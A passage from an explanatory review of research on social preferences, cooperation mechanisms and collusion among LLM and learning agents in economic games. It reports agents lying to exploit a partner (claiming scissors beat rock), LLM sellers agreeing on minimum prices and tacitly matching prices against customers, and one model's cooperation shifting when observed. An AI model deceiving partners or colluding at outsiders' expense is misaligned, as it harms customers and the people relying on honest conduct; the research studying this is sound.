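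In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round with each other, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. Against a partner that always defected, they lost a little in the first round and then defected too.

Piche and colleagues also built Trust-and-Split, a game that requires conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of 10 coins at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. After exchanging one message each, the players say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than 10 in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 per player per round. If they are honest and leave all the coins to the player with the winning hand, they average 50.

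The comparison included agents trained on the sum of both rewards, which is what the prosocial objective becomes when λ is very large. "Selfish" agents were trained on their own reward by the ordinary method.

| Agent and partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish with selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards with the same | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards with selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
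| Advantage Alignment with the same | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards did best with each other and worst with selfish partners. A selfish partner earned only 0.7 more with them than a cooperative one did, but reduced the agents' own reward by 32. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were better protected against selfish partners. With these agents, a partner earned more by reciprocating (41.6) than by being selfish (30.0).

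When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish learner against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate. When they trained one against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, it learned to exploit that model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

The protection harms some partners, because Advantage Alignment agents took advantage of those that cooperated unconditionally. The method is also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down. Training also requires the partner's advantages, which are difficult to obtain if another company owns the partner.

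### Inferring a preference from choices

After training or prompting an agent, a designer needs to know what preference it has acquired, but its choices alone are not enough to identify it. A selfish agent may cooperate because it expects to meet its partner again, and an agent with a guilt term of 0.6 may defect because it expects its partner to defect.

Mistakes add to the ambiguity. Suppose an agent cooperates 27 per cent of the time with a partner it knows will cooperate, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A common model of imperfect choice sets the odds of cooperating at e^(kd), where d is how much better cooperating is under the agent's objective and k is how consistently the agent picks the better action. With a prosocial weight, d is λ − 2 against a cooperator and 3λ − 1 against a defector. Very different agents then fit the same observation:

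| λ | Consistency (k) | Cooperates with a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 27% | Over 99% |

The first agent is selfish and careless, and the third is strongly prosocial and careful. Their behavior with a defector distinguishes them, which is why researchers need choices from several situations.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates an agent's preferences and mistakes together. Its formula has weights for the agent's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Five other parameters describe how the agent departs from the best choice: how consistent it is, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat itself, and how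 often it chooses at random. The prompts included the rule each scripted partner followed, so the agents would not have to guess it.

They fitted this model to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games: one about a public good, one about avoiding a shared loss and one about a common resource. They also gave the models 15 tests in which they divided money or chose between fixed outcomes. Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave their own and others' payoffs about equal weight in the tests, but gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff in the games. In terms of the prosocial objective, λ was very large in the tests and close to zero in the games.

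Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. The scripted partners may explain part of it, since an agent may have little reason to be generous to a partner that follows a fixed rule.

Abels and colleagues then gave the models 24 personas with different priorities. The models' behavior in the games reflected broad differences between the personas, but finer differences were harder to detect. The partner's estimated share of the weight on payoffs averaged 0.05 when the instructions gave the partner's payoff no weight and 0.93 when they gave it all the weight. Personas that should have put a third or a half of their total weight on payoffs had nearly the same estimates, at 0.47 and 0.48. Personas told to value only the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the shared-loss game but 0.42 in the common-resource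 game.

A prompt can therefore make an agent much more or less prosocial, but designers can't rely on it to set λ precisely. This imprecision could decide the outcome when a group's results change sharply with λ, as they did in Commons Harvest.

Estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others, often as well as the persona's instructions did. Standard tests were less predictive. Saponara and colleagues also found no overall link between models' SVO in a standard test and how they played the Centipede Game. Even reversing the order of the options changed some models' scores. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. A designer who wants to know how an agent will treat others in a game should therefore test it in games.

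### Cooperation that spreads by talk

LLM agents can influence one another through conversation, so a designer may not need to train every member of a group. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two teams of five agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, team members spoke in turn and then voted on their team's move. One member was a "seed", a copy of Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on cooperative arguments written by a larger model.

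| Fifth member of a team of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents | Rounds in which the team cooperated |
| --- | --- |
| Another unmodified agent | 25% |
| Cooperative seed | 62% |
| Cooperative seed that stated its vote without arguing | 38% |
| Copy fine-tuned on general reasoning | 41% |

Most of the seed's influence came from its arguments. But the copy with no cooperative training also raised cooperation by 16 points, so the content of the training may account for little more than half of the 37-point increase. The effect also varied between stories with the same payoffs. In a separate set of runs, one seed raised cooperation from 38 to 80 per cent in a story about sharing computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 per cent in one about trade.

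The spread of cooperation also depended on which agents could hear the seed. Hsing and colleagues placed seeds in a simulated world where 100 agents moved around and traded in pairs. Even when 40 per cent of the agents were seeds, only 30 per cent of attempted trades between the unmodified agents succeeded, compared with 35 per cent without seeds.

In that world, fine-tuning could also outweigh the prompt. When every agent was instructed to exploit others, populations of trained agents completed 92 per cent of their trades, compared with 22 per cent for untrained populations. This is reassuring if the instruction comes from an attacker, but it also means an owner may be unable to change the agent's behaviour with a prompt.

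A high cooperation rate can be bad for the team. In the team game, each side scores 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, but a team that cooperates with a defector gets −6 while the defector gets 6. Hsing and colleagues kept only training examples that favoured cooperation whatever the other team had done, and removed those that argued for retaliation. A persuasive seed could therefore convince its whole team to keep cooperating with a team that defects. Seeds can also spread defection, and one trained to argue for it reduced cooperation among LLaMA-3.1-8B agents from 62 to 13 per cent.

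Some of the cooperation lasted after the seeds were replaced with unmodified agents. In teams that had reached stable cooperation with three seeds, the replacement lowered the cooperation rate from 100 to 83 per cent. With one seed, it fell from 93 to 64 per cent. However, the remaining agents still saw the result of the previous round, so they may have been responding to past cooperation rather than acting on a lasting change in their values.

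In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. Groups of ten played ten rounds of a public goods game, with agents built on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Some groups included one or two "anchors", simple bots that always contributed everything they had. Without anchors, the agents' contributions started at about 55 per cent of their wealth and declined. One anchor stopped the decline, and two produced a slight increase.

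Hu and colleagues also asked each agent to predict what the others would contribute. Agents gave less relative to their predictions with two anchors than with none. Contributions were higher because the group was more generous, even though agents were less willing to match what they expected from others. GPT-4.1 was an exception when there were two anchors and contributions were public, which suggests that it responded to being observed.

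Each agent then played a single round with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. Agents that had played with anchors did not contribute significantly different amounts from those that had not, and most agents returned to self-interest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied without adopting a norm. The test supports the claim that the anchors had no lasting effect, but it doesn't show that the earlier cooperation was insincere. The new game removed the anchors, the familiar partners and any future rounds, so an agent that sincerely cooperates only with cooperators might also contribute less there.

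Unlike seeds, anchors don't make arguments, so the two experiments don't show whether the effects of persuasion would last under the same test. For now, a designer who relies on a few cooperative agents will probably need to keep them in the group.

### Models that reason more

Post-training increasingly teaches models to reason before answering, which may make them less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in six games about cooperation and punishment. In repeated play, groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less. Hsing and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues as further evidence that better reasoning can increase free riding. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same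 Prisoner's Dilemma that GPT-4o played generously.

A selfish agent that calculates correctly will defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so better reasoning should reduce cooperation there unless the agent also values what others receive. The lower earnings in repeated games are more worrying, because reciprocity can make cooperation the better choice even for selfish agents. The models compared also differ in more than reasoning. For example, o3-mini is a small model that its developer optimised for science and coding, so its training may explain part of its behaviour.

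Social preferences don't shift in a consistent direction from older to newer models. Saponara and colleagues found that, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 always passed in the equal-shares Centipede Game, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third turn on. Because neither model was reasoning when it chose, reasoning can't explain the change. They suggest that the developer may have corrected GPT-5.1's tendency to please its users. In Anthropic's conflict experiments described earlier, Mythos 5 agents nearly always negotiated a truce, while two older models mostly did not. An owner who upgrades an agent's underlying model may therefore unintentionally shift its social preferences in either direction, so the owner has to measure them again.

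## Social preferences compared with enforceable rules

The operator of a marketplace for AI agents can't choose the preferences of agents that belong to other people, but it can often set the rules for how they interact. The agents can then stay selfish, because contracts, mediators, reputations or transfers of reward make it in their interest to cooperate. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, favours this approach for open systems, where nobody can assume that every agent has the same moral instructions, or that an agent told to give up reward will keep doing so under pressure to earn more.

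### Changing the game instead of the agents

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a contract makes cooperation the better reply to either action if it fines a defector more than 2 or requires a defector to pay a cooperator more than 2. Once both agents have signed and someone can enforce the terms, both cooperate and neither pays.

A mediator acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a policy that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent has delegated, an agent gets 3 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the other agent hasn't, it gets the same payoff either way. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and the mediator doesn't need the power to fine anyone.

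Reputation lets agents treat a partner according to how it treated others, but the result depends on what earns a good reputation. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 500 simple learners that met at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma and could see each other's reputations. Cooperation spread under "stern judging", where an agent gets a good reputation by cooperating with reputable partners and defecting against disreputable ones. It also spread under a milder rule, which gives an agent a bad reputation only for defecting against a reputable partner. Cooperation collapsed when any defection gave an agent a bad reputation, probably because agents then damaged their own reputations by refusing to cooperate with known defectors. Even under the first two rules, a critical mass of agents had to start using reputation before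 the rest followed.

Agents can also transfer some of their reward to each other. Gifting adds an action for doing this, which can help selfish learners find the better equilibrium in a risky game such as the Stag Hunt. But an agent that considers only the current round has no reason to give anything away. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) instead has agents commit in advance to sharing a proportion of their future rewards, and calculates the smallest proportion that resolves a given dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each agent must pass on 40 per cent, which creates the same incentives as λ = 2. An agent that exploits a cooperator then keeps only 3 of its 5, no more than it would get from mutual cooperation.

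*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, contracts and mediation can make that outcome an equilibrium. Repetition and reputation can do the same if further rounds are likely enough and agents can see full histories. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to refuse all contracts and defect. Agents offered a good rule may therefore still settle on defection, as they may when a guilt term turns the game into a Stag Hunt.

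### How language-model agents use the rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested the rules on six language models in more than 50,000 decisions. The models, instructed to maximise their own points, played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. For contracts and mediation, the agents wrote their own proposals and voted on them.

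In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after simulated competition in which models with higher payoffs became more common. This simulation could not include reputation.

| Rule | Average score | After competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
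| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition favoured defection when there was no enforceable rule, but adding a rule made it favour cooperation. This change is the best evidence for Tewolde's approach. In an unmodified Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, competition works against unconditional cooperators.

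The theorem does not predict such different scores. Tewolde suggests that agents find some rules easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate, but an agent that sees a partner's history has to work out what the history implies. In the reputation games, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners with no history. Tewolde also stresses that the ranking applies to these particular versions of the rules, and that reputation might do better if agents could first agree on a norm for judging one another.

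Agents can gain unequally even when the average payoff is high. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" here. Agents can thus exploit one another through the terms of a contract as well as by defecting.

Contracts did much worse in a simulated market. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, assigned each of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents one of three goods to produce. A unit cost its producer 1 and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it, so the agents had to trade. An agent could cheat by accepting an offer, taking the goods and delivering nothing. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen introduced as many as 16 saboteurs that always cheated. The table gives the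 average honest agent's total payoff.

| Rule | How it works | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mediation | A neutral program completes the trade if both sides delegate | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can drop trading partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program monitors all agents, then fines or suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only talk and remember past trades | 1,209 |
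| Contracts | Agents sign individual deals, with a penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 to file, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 852 |
| Sanctions | Any agent can pay 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

Contracts reduced trades from 12,563 to 2,717. Agents rejected 723 of the 4,817 contracts, left another 725 unanswered, and breached about a fifth of those that came due. In CoopEval, one vote settled the terms of a game, whereas agents in this market had to negotiate and sign a contract for each trade. They also had an alternative to formal rules, because they met repeatedly and could avoid partners that had cheated them. Sanctions failed because each agent preferred to let others pay for them, a problem that an envy term can address.

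Ng and Shen then replaced the simple saboteurs with language-model agents instructed to disrupt the mediated market. After several attempts to improve the attack, the honest agents' payoff was 13 per cent lower than with simple saboteurs, but trade never collapsed. Every figure comes from a single run with one model, so the small differences in the middle of the ranking mean little.

The form of a contract also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board by paying coloured chips, which they could also spend on each other's moves. Agents often promised to pay for a later move, but on average broke about a third of these promises. Some pairs then negotiated contracts that a program carried out automatically, while others left their agreements in ordinary language and a judge model interpreted them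 at each move.

On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract written as a program and 46 per cent with one written in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract usually left out some of the moves the agents needed, so the agents still had to trade. The ordinary-language contracts discouraged these additional trades. Agents made fewer offers under them, and when they turned down a trade they nearly always cited the contract.

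### Facts that a contract cannot use

In CoopEval, a contract could refer to every action that mattered. Huang and colleagues argue that many real contracts can't, and that selfish agents will then fall short however well the contract is written.

Suppose two agents maintain each other's servers. On some days both servers need repair A, and on equally many days both need repair B. The agents can see which. The right repair costs the agent that does it 2 and is worth 3 to the other agent, while the wrong repair costs 1 and is worth nothing. An auditor can verify which repair an agent did but not which one the server needed. The argument then goes as follows:

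1. A contract can depend only on what someone can verify, so it must set the same terms for both kinds of day.
2. The best action differs between those days. Huang and colleagues call such a set of states an "incontractible cell".
3. Selfish agents miss the best outcome on some days. They will do A on the right days only if the contract pays at least 1 more for A than for B, and B on the right days only if it pays at least 1 more for B than for A. No contract can do both.
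4. Agents with a large enough prosocial weight do the right repair anyway. If λ is at least 2, each ends up with 1 per day. Selfish agents average 0 at best, whether they do nothing or a contract makes them do A every day.

A contract can sometimes prevent a loss even when the best action varies. If both repairs cost 1, for example, the contract could require a repair of either kind, and selfish agents would have no reason to choose the wrong one. Huang and colleagues therefore assume strict incontractibility, which means that under any contract, there is a positive probability of a state in which no outcome with the highest W is an equilibrium for selfish agents. The loss follows almost immediately, since any equilibrium that selfish agents reach in such a state has a lower W. The theorem is correct, but its importance depends on how often the assumption holds.

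Huang and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee it in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first is that defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, so no penalty can target defection. The second is that penalties are capped too low to deter defection. For example, if an agent gains 2 by defecting and the largest possible fine is 1.5, it still profits from defecting. Both conditions are plausible for AI agents, which may do work whose quality is hard to check or have owners who can't pay large fines. Huang and colleagues don't estimate how common these conditions are.

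A cleverer contract can sometimes avoid the problem. The agents in the server example both know which repair is right, so the contract could require each to report it. If the reports match, the agents must make that repair, and if they differ, both agents pay a fine of 10. Each agent then does best by telling the truth if the other does. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a general argument of this kind in 1999. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this argument but reply that other economists dispute its assumption that the parties won't renegotiate. Two agents with conflicting reports would both gain by agreeing to cancel the fine.

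Even when the assumption holds, the loss may be tiny. The guaranteed minimum is the probability of the rarest state multiplied by the smallest loss from any outcome that isn't the best. With 100 equally likely states and a smallest loss of 0.1, this comes to 0.001. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Huang and colleagues claim only that no "common" mechanism can eliminate the loss.

The prosocial remedy also requires that agents know things the contract can't use, and that all of them have the preference. An agent that can't tell which repair a server needs will choose wrongly half the time, however much it values the other agent's payoff. Huang and colleagues proved that adding λW never removes an equilibrium that already has the highest W, because leaving it can't raise either the agent's own payoff or the total. But adding λW can create worse equilibria, as it did in the example of the three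 players and their detours.

### Games with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested the argument with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B in 27,000 one-shot games. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some had instructions to maximise the total payoff, and some had neither instruction. They played versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, set in stories such as two companies deciding how to handle AI risks. In half the games, agents also chose between high and low effort, and contracts could not mention that choice.

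The agents played without a contract, with a negotiated agreement that nobody enforced, or with an agreement that another model had turned into code. The code could change the agents' actions, fine the agents or transfer payoffs between them. The table shows the percentage of games with hidden effort that ended in the outcome with the highest total payoff, averaged over the five models. Huang and colleagues call this measure "efficiency".

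| Game and contract | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, none | 0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced code | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag Hunt, none | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100 |
| Stag Hunt, unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag Hunt, enforced code | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated 82 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98 per cent in the Stag Hunt, but they often chose low effort. In games without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under these contracts was only 16 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

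The efficiency figures make the loss look larger than it is. Huang and colleagues' formula turns the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 into a game with these payoffs when both agents cooperate:

| | High effort | Low effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High effort | 2.67, 2.67 | 2.17, 3 |
| Low effort | 3, 2.17 | 2, 2 |

If a contract enforces cooperation, the agents still face a game of Chicken over effort. In its pure equilibria, one agent works hard and the other doesn't, for a total payoff of 5.17. The best possible total is 5.33, and selfish agents without a contract get 1.33, so the contract can achieve 96 per cent of the possible improvement. Yet a game that ends this way counts as a failure in the table. In practice, the selfish agents fell well short of this equilibrium. Under enforced contracts, they earned 63 per cent of what prosocial agents earned without contracts in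 the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 87 per cent in the Stag Hunt.

These games also test a narrower claim than the theorem's. The best outcome is always for both agents to cooperate with high effort, so the difficulty is that a contract can't verify their actions, not that the best action changes between states.

Huang and colleagues estimated λ for each model from games without contracts, hidden effort or instructions about what to value. They used a model of imperfect choice similar to the one in the previous section. The estimate was 0.11 for GPT-5.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.36, and zero for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma and Grok. It was 4.1 for GPT-4o, but that model's choices were too inconsistent to establish a clear upper limit. A negative λ would have fitted GPT-5.4 Mini's choices slightly better, but the method did not allow negative values.

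From these estimates, Huang and colleagues conclude that four of the five models would not close the gap without being made prosocial, but their own table gives reason to doubt this. Agents without instructions reached the best outcome in 87 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas with enforced contracts and 89 per cent with unenforced ones. Gemma, whose estimated λ was zero, reached it in every game with an unenforced agreement, where a purely selfish agent would have put in less effort. The agreements apparently changed the models' objectives, so a λ estimated without an agreement does not predict their behaviour with one. The prompts may have contributed, since a published example reminded agents to honour their commitment.

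### Five agents and a lake

Huang and colleagues' other experiment used GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents share a natural resource. Five agents fish from a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, see what everyone caught and discuss what to do. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. Agents that empty the lake in the first month get an average of 20 tons each, while agents that each take 10 tons a month get 120 tons each over a year.

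Huang and colleagues ran 900 simulations, varying the number of prosocial agents from none to five. Each month, the agents could vote on a contract, which was either unenforced or turned into code. In half the runs, the fish multiplied by a random factor, so the agents could not write the sustainable catch into a contract in advance.

Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the group's total catch by about 120 tons on average and made the fish stock last about four months longer. It also reduced overfishing and made catches slightly more equal. Unenforced contracts raised the total catch by about 30 tons. Enforced contracts didn't raise it, and they lowered it by 28 tons when the fish doubled predictably.

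Enforced contracts failed most when agents could have written the ideal contract, so facts that a contract can't use explain little of the failure. Agents set limits far below the sustainable catch and rarely raised them later. When a contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12 per cent of rounds. Prosocial agents made the same mistake. In one set of five runs with prosocial GPT-4o agents and enforced contracts, all five lakes survived, but in three of them each agent caught only about a ton a month.

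Selfish agents tried to overfish less often under enforced contracts (28 per cent of rounds) than under unenforced ones (39 per cent). In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave Grok the same contracts and changed only whether it expected them to be enforced. Expecting enforcement reduced violations from 27 to 4 per cent in the one-shot games and from 85 to 51 per cent in the fishing game. The fishing contract allowed only 3 tons a month, so some of the violations in that game may have been attempts to fish at a sensible level.

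The prompt instructed each prosocial agent to maximise the group's catch, and gave the example that if it caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, its reward would be 50. This corresponds to a very large λ, so the results don't show the effect of moderate weights. They also don't show whether a preference learned in training would have the same effect as one given in a prompt.

Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can make the resource collapse, and they recommend verifying agents' preferences before they work together. Such verification faces the problems with certificates described earlier. Their games also favoured agents that care about the total payoff, because the outcome with the highest total was always fair to both sides and nobody outside the group could lose from the agents' success.

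### Combining rules and preferences

Rules and preferences can substitute for each other when a contract covers everything that matters. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, adding a prosocial weight does not change what the agents do once someone enforces a fine above 2, and the fine has no effect if every agent already has λ above 2. The experiments fit this pattern. Contracts produced most of the improvement when there was no hidden effort, and prosocial agents in the one-shot games nearly always reached the best outcome without a contract.

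When a contract covers only part of what matters, the two can complement each other. In the server example, suppose the contract merely fines an agent that does no repair. Each agent's daily payoff is then:

| Agents | No contract | Contract requiring some repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 0 | −1 |
| Prosocial, λ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prosocial, λ = 3 | 1 | 1 |

Selfish agents respond to the contract by doing the wrong repair, because it lowers their own reward less than the right one, and they end up worse off than without the contract. Agents with λ = 1 do nothing without a contract, because the right repair lowers their own reward by 2 and raises the total by only 1. With the contract, their alternative is the wrong repair. Compared with that, the right repair lowers their own reward by only 1 and raises the total by 2, so they do it. The contract lowers the λ needed for the right repair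 from 2 to 1/2.

A contract won't always reduce the required weight. In the hidden-effort game above, both agents working hard is an equilibrium only if λ is at least 2, even when a contract enforces cooperation. An agent that saves on effort gains 0.33 and lowers the total by 0.17. Since the group would gain only 0.17 by preventing this, a designer might reasonably accept the loss.

Contracts can also limit how much a selfish agent takes from a prosocial one. Without a contract, a prosocial agent that cooperates with high effort in this game gets −0.33 against a high-effort defector. If a contract enforces cooperation, a selfish partner can still put in less effort, but the prosocial agent gets 2.17. This protection matters most in open systems, where other agents' preferences are uncertain.

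Combining social preferences with enforceable rules can also backfire. The cautious fishing contracts held back agents that already wanted the best result for the group. Hwang and Bowles found that altruism can weaken a rule if members have to punish one another. Automatic enforcement avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish.

The choice therefore depends on what the designer controls and can verify. The operator of an open marketplace has to start with rules, preferably ones that are easy for agents to use, such as mediation. A developer who trains a whole team can also give its agents a prosocial weight. This is most useful when work cannot be checked under a contract but the agents can judge its value to the others.

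## Collusion at the expense of outsiders

A prosocial weight rewards an agent for increasing W, which includes only the payoffs the designer chooses. In the fishing simulation described above, nobody outside the group could lose from the agents' success. But when sellers cooperate, much of their gain comes at their customers' expense. Whether the objective "own payoff + λW" helps or harms the public therefore depends on whether W includes those customers.

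### The same weight with and without customers

Suppose two firms each decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and production costs nothing, so a firm earns its own output times the price. If W is the sum of the two profits and both firms have the same λ, the equilibrium price is

(1 + 2λ)/(3 + 4λ).

Selfish firms charge 1/3. The price rises to 3/7 at λ = 1 and approaches 1/2, the monopoly price, as λ grows. Each firm holds back output because producing more would lower the price the other firm gets.

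Customers gain the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, known as consumer surplus. If W includes this as well as the profits, the price becomes

1/(3 + 2λ),

which is 1/5 at λ = 1 and falls towards 0 as λ grows.

| Objective | Price | Firms' profits | Consumer surplus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
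| λ = 1, W counts firms only | 0.429 | 0.245 | 0.163 | 0.408 |
| Very large λ, W counts firms only | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| λ = 1, W includes customers | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.320 | 0.480 |
| Very large λ, W includes customers | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When W includes only the firms, raising λ from 0 to 1 makes them better off by 0.023 and their customers worse off by 0.059. When W also includes the customers, a λ of 1 removes much of the mark-up that selfish firms would charge. A price of 0 is best for everyone combined only because production is free here. In a market with production costs, a very large λ would push the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, leaving the firms nothing to cover fixed costs such as research.

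The firms' payoffs are identical to those in the Tragedy of the Commons described earlier, and in both games a λ of 1 makes the players hold back by the same amount. That restraint preserves a resource in the commons but makes goods scarcer and more expensive in the market. A designer who looks only at the group's own payoffs therefore can't tell whether the agents are conserving a resource or acting as a cartel.

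A preference for equality between the firms can also support high prices. If each firm produces 1/4, the price is at the monopoly level. A firm that produces slightly more gains 0.25 in profit per extra unit and reduces its rival's profit by 0.25, so its lead grows by 0.5. With a guilt term of β = 0.5, the penalty cancels the gain, and the monopoly price is an equilibrium. Without an envy term, every price from 1/3 to 1/2 is an equilibrium, so the result is harder to predict and potentially worse for customers.

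### Collusion between selfish agents

Selfish firms can also reach the monopoly price if they meet repeatedly. In the same market, each firm earns 0.125 per round at the monopoly price and 0.111 when they compete. If only one firm expands its output, it earns 0.141 for that round. If both firms would respond to any cheating by competing from then on, they can sustain the monopoly price as long as the probability of another round is at least 53 per cent.

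Giving both firms a λ of 1, with W limited to their profits, lowers this figure only to 51 per cent. The weight does more harm when the cartel fails, because the firms then set a price of 3/7 instead of 1/3.

Including customers in W changes the price the firms would want from a cartel. If they could coordinate perfectly, they would choose 1/(2 + 2λ). Once λ reaches 1/2, even a successful cartel charges no more than selfish competitors would, and at λ = 1 it charges less than they would, at a price of 1/4.

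Selfish learning agents colluded in experiments well before language models could run a business. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated a standard pricing game between independent agents that used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that these agents systematically learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude.

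Language-model agents can start colluding much faster. In its August 2026 work on groups of agents, Anthropic had three to eight agents play a game in which each set a price for its goods. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until almost no profit is left. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

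Even without any direct communication channel, the agents kept colluding by watching a public board of listings and matching one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic describes the agents' behavior but not how far prices rose, so the experiment is better evidence that collusion arises easily than of how much it would cost customers.

### Moral training in a pricing game

Lu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether preference training changes collusion. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on selfish choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma ("homo economicus") and another on moral choices ("homo moralis"), then had both copies act as sellers.

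Two firms sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. The price would be about 1.47 if each maximised its own profit in a single round, and about 1.93 if one owner controlled both. In each run, two agents set the firms' prices for 300 rounds. They could see up to 100 rounds of past prices and profits, and they kept notes on their plans and what they had learned.

Lu and colleagues used a "collusive" prompt that emphasised protecting long-run profit, and a "competitive" one that encouraged the agents to explore and included a reminder that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

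| Agent and rival | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original GPT-4o with the same | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Selfish with selfish | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Moral with moral | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Selfish with moral | 1.656 | 1.483 |
| Moral with selfish | 1.683 | 1.490 |

The original model colluded most, and pairs of moral agents charged least under both prompts. These prices and the game's demand formula imply that, under the collusive prompt, consumer surplus would be about 45 per cent lower than at the competitive price with two original GPT-4o agents, 32 per cent lower with two selfish agents and 21 per cent lower with two moral agents.

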